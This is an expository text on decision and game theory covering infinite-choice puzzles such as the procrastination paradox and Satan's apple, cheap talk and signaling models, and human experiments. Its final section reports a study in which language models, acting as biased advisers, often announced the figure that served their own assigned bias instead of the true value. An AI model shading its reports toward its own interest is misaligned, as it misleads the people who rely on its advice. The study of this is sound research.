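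Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the sudden drop "discontinuity at infinity". They note that agents in these situations are vulnerable to a money pump, even though their preferences have no obvious defect. For example, a dealer could charge the wine's owner half of what each day's delay adds to the wine's value. An owner who first plans to open the bottle on day 1, when it is worth 0.5, gains from every delay. After infinitely many delays, the owner has no wine and has paid fees worth 0.25. This happens without the circular preferences that made the pizza buyer lose money.

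### Leaving it to a later agent

The wine drinker waits because waiting brings something better. An agent may also put off a task forever because doing it later is just as good.

In the procrastination paradox, there is an endless line of agents, one for each time step, and each can press a button. An agent gets 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. They all follow a sensible rule, which is to press the button unless they can prove that a later agent will.

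If each agent trusts the next one's proofs, nobody ever presses the button. The first agent knows that the second will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. Since it trusts that proof, it can conclude in either case that someone after it will press the button, so it doesn't press. The second agent reasons the same way about the third, and so on down the line.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about this kind of trust. It states that if every theory in an infinite series contains the usual axioms of arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then the theories have only nonstandard models. This means they can be true only of number systems with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. An agent that used such a theory to count time steps might prove that someone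 presses the button at some step, even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step.

The post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the same problem arises without proofs. Its agents consult an imaginary oracle that gives the probabilities of what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. If the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent presses, the probability for the agents after 5 would also be below 1. Agent 5 would then have to press, so the oracle's probability should have been 1. The same argument applies to every agent, so the oracle must always say that someone from that agent onward is certain to press. But it can also predict, for each agent, that the agent won't press. Each agent then does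 as predicted, and no one presses the button.

Unlike the wine problem, this problem has a best option. Pressing the button is worth 1 at any time, and no other plan is worth more, so the agents can fail only through how they break ties. This limits the earlier conclusion that picking between equally good options does no harm. Each pick may be harmless if someone eventually presses the button, but an infinite series of picks can mean that no one ever does.

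Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar case with one person. Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think he was irrational only if, at the start, he could have formed an intention that made him more likely to say "1" and he didn't.

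Random picking would solve both problems. If each agent in the line has an independent 1% chance of pressing the button, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of the first 500 will press it, and someone is certain to press it eventually. A small preference for pressing earlier would also work, because the first agent would press at once.

One participant in the discussion of the oracle post doubted that the paradox matters, because real agents never face infinite time, and many methods of reasoning fail when they do. The participant also asked whether, in a finite setting, every agent could leave the button to the next one. They can't if they reason correctly, because the last agent has nobody to leave it to and knows that it must press. The participant's best argument for studying the paradox was that a person in the line would see at once that waiting never works, and would press the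 button straight away, even with endless time ahead. A theory that misses this hasn't captured how people reason, which makes it harder to be confident about AI systems that reason as the theory describes. This is a reasonable motive for studying the paradox, but it isn't evidence that a real machine would procrastinate forever.

### Satan's apple

Infinitely many choices can cause trouble even if they all happen within an hour. In a puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank gives a man ten numbered roubles at 12:00, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he holds. It makes the same offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, halving the gap each time. He gains nine roubles from each offer, but by 1:00 he has none left, because he has burned each rouble at some point. Each offer was good on its own, but he shouldn't have accepted all of them.

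In the main example, Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She can stay in the Garden of Eden as long as she takes only finitely many. She most wants to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives numbers for the example. The first piece is half of the apple, the second is a quarter, the third is an eighth, and so on. Eating a piece brings utility equal to its size, and losing the Garden brings −10:

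| Pieces Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 |
| The first 3 | 0.875 |
| The first 10 | 0.999 |
| All of them | −9 |

Satan argues that Eve should take the first piece whatever else she does. If she takes finitely many others, she can take one more and still keep the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she loses the Garden anyway and may as well have the extra apple. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with −9.

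If Eve has to decide on all of the pieces at once, it is a mistake to combine the arguments for taking each piece into an argument for taking them all. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her choice with choosing an outfit for a party. If green trousers look better than any others whatever else you wear, then the best outfit must include them, because switching to them would improve any outfit without them. This reasoning requires that there be a best outfit, which is certain only when you have finitely many outfits. Eve has no best selection of pieces, because she can improve any finite selection by adding one more piece. Taking each piece can therefore be better than leaving it even though taking them all is worse than taking none.

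If Eve decides about the pieces one at a time, she should refuse the first piece if taking it would cause her to take all the rest. If she is certain that no decision will affect any other, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though she will then lose the Garden.

They make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors, each in a separate cubicle and each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 wants only what is best for Eve, but has no influence on the others. Whatever they do, she is better off if advisor 37 takes piece 37. Because the advisors can't coordinate, each takes their piece, and together they get her thrown out. It seems that no single advisor has made a mistake. But the comparison with Eve is less convincing, since she can remember what she has done and think about what she will do next.

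### Choosing a day anyway

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's problem is that she can't bind herself, meaning commit irrevocably to a plan. If she could commit to taking only the first million pieces, she would keep the Garden and nearly all of the apple. An ordinary intention to stop at a million isn't enough, because once she got there she would have a good reason to take the next piece.

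The commitment also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece by accident, she would be certain to take infinitely many and lose the Garden, just as a small random chance guarantees that someone will press the button.

Meacham objects to using binding to defend standard decision theory. The defense relies on what he calls the Binding Principle, that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. He argues that this principle has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. His objection has some force here. Eve can predict that she will lose the Garden if she follows standard decision theory, and someone who stopped after 100 pieces would do much better. It is hard to see why this shouldn't count against a theory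 of good decisions.

For a machine, the disagreement may matter less, because its designers can often give it a way to commit itself. The wine drinker could likewise put the bottle in a device that opens it automatically on day 99. But being able to commit doesn't help in choosing the number, because day 100 would be better than day 99, and a million and one pieces would be better than a million.

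When no act is best, an agent can settle for one that is good enough. Meacham lets the agent choose any act whose expected utility is within 1/10^n of the upper limit, for some large n. If n is 2, someone can open the wine on any day from day 99 onward, and if n is 3, they have to wait until at least day 999. The rule doesn't determine n, but this hardly matters, because anyone who opens the wine on day 99 or later loses at most 0.01 compared with any other choice.

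It matters much more when there is no upper limit, as when an agent can name any number and receives that much utility. Meacham lets such an agent choose any act with an expected utility of at least 10^n. If n is 6, the agent may name a million, although it would get a million times as much by naming a trillion. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same distinction with an example in which God offers to let someone live for any finite time they choose. "Pick a large number" is useful advice if the value of a longer life approaches a limit, but if every extra year is worth as much as the last, such advice is possible only relative to an arbitrary threshold.

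An agent that applies a threshold day by day may still wait forever. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) discusses someone who can produce one unit of value now, or wait and produce two, or wait again and produce three, and so on. A rule that accepts anything above ten units allows them to stop at eleven, but it also allows them to wait, because they could then produce more. They can keep waiting without breaking the rule and never produce anything.

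The encyclopedia's solution is to apply the threshold to whole strategies. "Produce eleven units at step eleven" is good enough, but "always wait" isn't. This raises the question of whether an act is right because of its own consequences or because it follows a rule with good consequences. The solution works only if the agent keeps to its strategy. An agent that plans to open the wine on day 99, but switches whenever it finds a better strategy, will postpone to day 100 when day 99 arrives, and then postpone again the next day.

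Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop without having to commit itself, but the best day to stop depends on the discount factor. In the wine example, the best day is 3 for a factor of 0.9, 9 or 10 (a tie) for 0.99, and 31 for 0.999. As the factor approaches 1, the best day moves later without limit. An agent that really prefers its wine sooner has a good reason to use a particular factor, but if it chose the factor only to escape the puzzle, the choice of day is as arbitrary as before.

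Discounting can also give the wrong answer about how long civilization should last. The suggested fix for the procrastination paradox is a utility function in which sufficiently late actions make little difference. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a supporter of this idea asked whether a wonderful human civilization that dies after some finite time, however long, could be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who answers no can't use this kind of utility function.

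We could also deny that rationality always permits some option. If it is irrational to choose an option when a better one is available, then every choice in the wine problem is irrational. Such a dilemma may not require infinity. *Vague Projects* discusses a "self-torturer", who gets money each time she turns up a device that causes her pain. At each setting it seems worth going one step further, but if she keeps going she will end up in unbearable pain and would gladly return all the money to go back to the start. Both stopping and continuing seem irrational. Her problem, unlike the wine drinker's, comes from circular preferences. She prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last.

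Calling every choice about when to open the wine irrational ignores that some choices are better than others. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest ranking the choices instead of asking which one is rational. Someone who asks God for two years of life does better than someone who asks for one, and someone who opens the wine on day 99 does much better than someone who never opens it. The ranking doesn't explain why anyone would pick day 99 in particular, which they compare with Buridan's ass choosing between two identical piles of hay. But unlike the ass, which has no reason to regret its choice, the wine drinker would always have done better to wait another day.

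## Messages that cost nothing to send

Opening a bottle of wine changes something even if nobody is watching, but a message may matter only through what its listener does. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff, even when it is false. All such messages give the sender the same payoff unless the listener would respond to them differently.

### One lantern or two

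The philosopher David Lewis used games of this kind to explain how language could rest on convention. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) retell his example from the American Revolution in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments. The sexton of a church sees what the British soldiers are doing and hangs lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere what to warn people about.

Lewis's version has three possible situations, but two are enough. Suppose the soldiers are equally likely to come by land or by sea, the sexton shows one lantern or two, and Revere warns of an attack by land or by sea. Both men get 1 if the warning is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sexton has four strategies, since he can use either code or show the same number of lanterns whatever he sees. Revere also has four, since he can read the lanterns either way or give the same warning regardless. This makes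 16 combinations:

| What they do | Combinations | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same code | 2 | 1 |
| They use opposite codes | 2 | 0 |
| At least one of them ignores what he sees | 12 | 1/2 |

The two successful combinations are equally good, so it is arbitrary whether one lantern means land or sea, but using either code doubles what the men would get without one. Once Revere reads one lantern as land, the sexton has a decisive reason to use it that way. Lewis thought people could settle on a convention by agreeing on it, by choosing an option that stands out, or by following precedent.

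Precedent alone can give messages a shared meaning. In an experiment by Blume and three other economists, groups of six senders and six receivers played a two-state game for 20 rounds with changing partners. The messages were the letters A and B, and the experimenters arranged the game so that neither code was obvious. Everyone could see which messages senders had used for which states in earlier rounds. Averaged over 15 groups, the pairs' success rate was 48% in the first round, no better than guessing, and rose to 74% in the tenth and 95% in the last.

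Conventions are harder to establish without a shared history. In a later experiment that Blume and colleagues describe, players saw only the results of their own rounds. With two equally likely states, they succeeded about 80% of the time after 60 rounds, but with three states, only three of ten groups developed a complete code.

### An engineer who wants a higher wall

The sexton and Revere want the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied senders whose interests differ from the listener's.

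Suppose an engineer knows the ideal height t of a town's flood wall, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 meter. The engineer sends the town a message, and the town chooses a height a. The town's loss is (a − t)² and the engineer's is (a − t − b)², so the engineer always wants the wall b meters higher than the town does. Let b be 1/20, or 5 centimeters.

The engineer can't credibly report the exact height. If the town believed every number, an engineer who knew that t was 0.40 would say 0.45. The town would learn to subtract 0.05, which would give the engineer a reason to add more.

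A vaguer report can be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender in effect reports which of several intervals contains the state. The most informative equilibrium for this engineer has three:

| Message | Ideal height | What the town builds |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 1/15 (0.07) |
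| "Medium" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 3/10 (0.30) |
| "High" | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 (0.73) |

An engineer who knows that t is 0.40 wants a wall of 0.45. Saying "medium" leads to a wall 0.15 lower than that, and saying "high" would lead to one 0.28 higher. The engineer would like to exaggerate slightly, but no message lets them, so they do better by truthfully saying "medium".

The boundaries follow from the engineer's indifference at each one. Let the interval below a boundary have length x and the interval above it length y. The town builds to the middle of an interval, so the two possible walls are x/2 below the boundary and y/2 above it. The engineer's ideal is b above the boundary and must lie halfway between them, which gives y = x + 4b. Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the last. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, their lengths add up to

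N·L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L can be positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 1/20, that expression equals 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. The first interval then has length L = 2/15 and the second has length 2/15 + 1/5 = 1/3, which puts the second boundary at 7/15. The engineer could use up to seven intervals if b were 0.01 and up to 22 if it were 0.001. If b is 1/4 or more, the engineer can't credibly convey any information.

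Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a proof that no cleverer use of language could avoid this limit. Take any two heights that the town might build after different messages. At some value of t, the engineer is indifferent between them. The town builds the lower wall only for values of t up to that point and the higher wall only for values from that point up, so the point itself lies between the two heights. The engineer's ideal there, which is b higher, lies between them as well. The two heights must therefore be at least b apart, and only finitely many can fit between 0 and 1. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired the original proof that these equilibria exist, which contained errors, but the theorem itself was correct.)

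The engineer also suffers from being able to lie for free:

| What the engineer reveals | Town's average loss | Engineer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| One of two intervals | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| One of three intervals | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The exact height | 0 | 0.0025 |

Complete honesty would be best for both sides, but it isn't an equilibrium. An engineer who could only tell the truth would lose about a seventh as much as one who can say anything.

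### When nobody listens

The first row of the table is also an equilibrium. If the town builds a wall of 0.5 whatever it hears, the engineer has no reason to prefer one message to another and may as well choose at random. If the messages are random, the town has no reason to listen. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap talk game has one, even when both sides want exactly the same thing. Choosing messages differently wouldn't help the engineer unless the town also started listening.

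Some economists have looked for a reason to rule babbling out. Wolitzky describes a test that an equilibrium passes if an engineer who knows that no wall is needed would not want to prove it. This engineer wants a wall of 0.05, so proving that no wall is needed would leave the wall 0.05 too low. The wall is 0.45 too high under babbling and 0.15 too high with two intervals, so in both cases the engineer would rather prove it. Only the equilibrium with three intervals passes, because the wall is then less than 0.02 too high.

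A cost of lying can lead to the same result. Suppose the engineer loses k times some measure of how far a message is from the truth, and that higher walls go with higher messages. As k shrinks toward zero, the remaining equilibria all pass the test. An arbitrarily small cost can therefore help settle which equilibrium to expect, a question that costless messages leave open.

Free messages can be informative even when the sender doesn't care which one the listener believes. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the seller says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The seller is indifferent between naming one good and naming the other, so gains nothing by lying. But if the seller got a small bonus for selling one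 of the goods and the buyer didn't know about it, the seller would probably name that good whether or not it was better. Wolitzky considers it unclear how well such equilibria survive small changes like this.

A limit on communication can sometimes help both sides. Blume and colleagues give an example based on an idea of the economist Roger Myerson, which we can retell with a worker who is equally likely to be an expert or a novice:

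| Task | Expert's payoff | Novice's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3 | 1 | 3 with an expert, 0 with a novice |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 0 | −1 | 0 with an expert, 3 with a novice |

If experts could reliably identify themselves, the manager would give everyone else the easy task. Novices would then claim to be experts, so the manager ignores all claims and assigns the medium task. Suppose instead that workers can report only by carrier pigeon, and half of the pigeons get lost. Only experts send one. If no pigeon arrives, the worker is a novice with probability 2/3, and the manager is willing to assign the medium task. Novices no longer have a reason to lie, and the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25 for both the manager and the workers.

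### Signals that separate people by cost

Employers can't use cheap talk to tell able job applicants from less able ones if all the applicants want the same high wage, because every applicant would claim to be able. The economist Michael Spence proposed in 1973 that education could solve this problem even if it taught workers nothing useful.

Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe are able and 1 to everyone else. Able workers find studying easier, so a year of education costs them 0.5, while it costs less able workers 1. If employers require y years of education for the higher wage, able workers gain by studying when 0.5y is below 1, and less able workers lose by studying when y is above 1. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two types, because only able workers choose to study. In general, a signal separates two types if the gain from being believed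 is at least the cost to the type that sends it and at most the cost to the other type.

The signal is credible because its cost differs between the types. If a course cost every worker 0.8, all of them would take it, and at 1.2 none would. Prices can be evidence of a single buyer's preferences, but this method needs a difference between senders. It can't work among agents that all have k = 0, since none of them loses anything by spending.

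Credible signals can also leave workers worse off. With a requirement of 1.5 years, an able worker earns 2 but keeps only 1.25 after subtracting the signal's cost of 0.75. If half of all workers are able and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5, and both types are better off.

Costly signaling has many equilibria too, but theorists can often narrow them down by asking what employers should conclude from an unexpected amount of education. Blume and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for cheap talk. Any equilibrium outcome of a cheap talk game can also occur in an equilibrium where senders use every message, so no message is unexpected.

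### Do people say too much?

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a sender saw a number s, which was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a receiver a number that didn't have to be s. The sender could also let the computer choose the message at random from several numbers. The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 − 10·|s − a|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 10·|s + d − a|^1.4, so d corresponds to b in Crawford and Sobel's theory. The three main sessions had 92 participants, and no two played each other more than once.

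The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium:

| d | State and message, predicted | State and message, actual | State and action, predicted | State and action, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

(The numbers are correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.)

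Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as the theory predicts. But whenever the theory predicted some vagueness, senders revealed more than it predicted. At d = 4 the only equilibrium is babbling, yet the messages were clearly related to the truth. Cai and Wang found no clear sign that this changed with practice, even over 31 rounds.

The messages at d = 4 contained useful information, but receivers trusted them too much to benefit from it. Receivers averaged 65.8 points and could have expected 71.6 by ignoring the messages and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with a predicted 29.5.

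Most senders weren't simply honest. When d was 4 and the message was 5, the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%. A sender who sees a 1 and expects the receiver to believe everything would say 5, because that is the action the sender wants. Cai and Wang could explain the behavior of about three quarters of their participants with a model in which some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them, other senders exaggerate to believers and other receivers correct for exaggeration, and others go a step further. This model fits the data better than equilibrium does, because a message exaggerated by a predictable amount still contains information.

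In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010) found the same pattern while tracking senders' eyes. The researchers could predict the true state from the messages and what senders looked at about twice as often as the equilibrium would allow. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which Blume and colleagues take as a sign of guilt or mental effort. If lying is unpleasant or tiring, messages in the laboratory aren't entirely costless, which may explain some of the extra honesty.

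The result doesn't seem to depend on one group of students or on numeric messages. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that Taiwanese participants also revealed more than predicted, though they came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three states. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, people who could write freely still exaggerated and revealed more than predicted.

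### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the position of the engineer. They told each model the state, the size of its bias and how the payoffs worked, and collected 39,569 messages. They measured information on a scale from 0, for messages unrelated to the state, to 1, for messages that reveal it:

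| b | Most intervals possible | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The averages leave out one model that often broke the required format.)

The models usually announced t + b, the height they wanted. A listener who knows b can subtract it to find the true value, t. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, made almost no difference.

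This is weak evidence that the models are honest or that they can't think strategically, although it looks like an extreme version of what people do. The listener was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's messages, so it corrected for the exaggeration. With such a listener, a sender that reveals everything loses only b², or 0.014 at b = 0.12, compared with about 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. Announcing t + b is also the best message to send to a listener who believes every number, so being vague would not have helped the sender in either case.

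Some of the models could describe the equilibrium with help. When the researchers told them how many intervals it had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. When the researchers instead gave them an impossibly large number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the number and stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages, depending on b. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, so it may have been reproducing a familiar formula instead of working out what a listener would believe.
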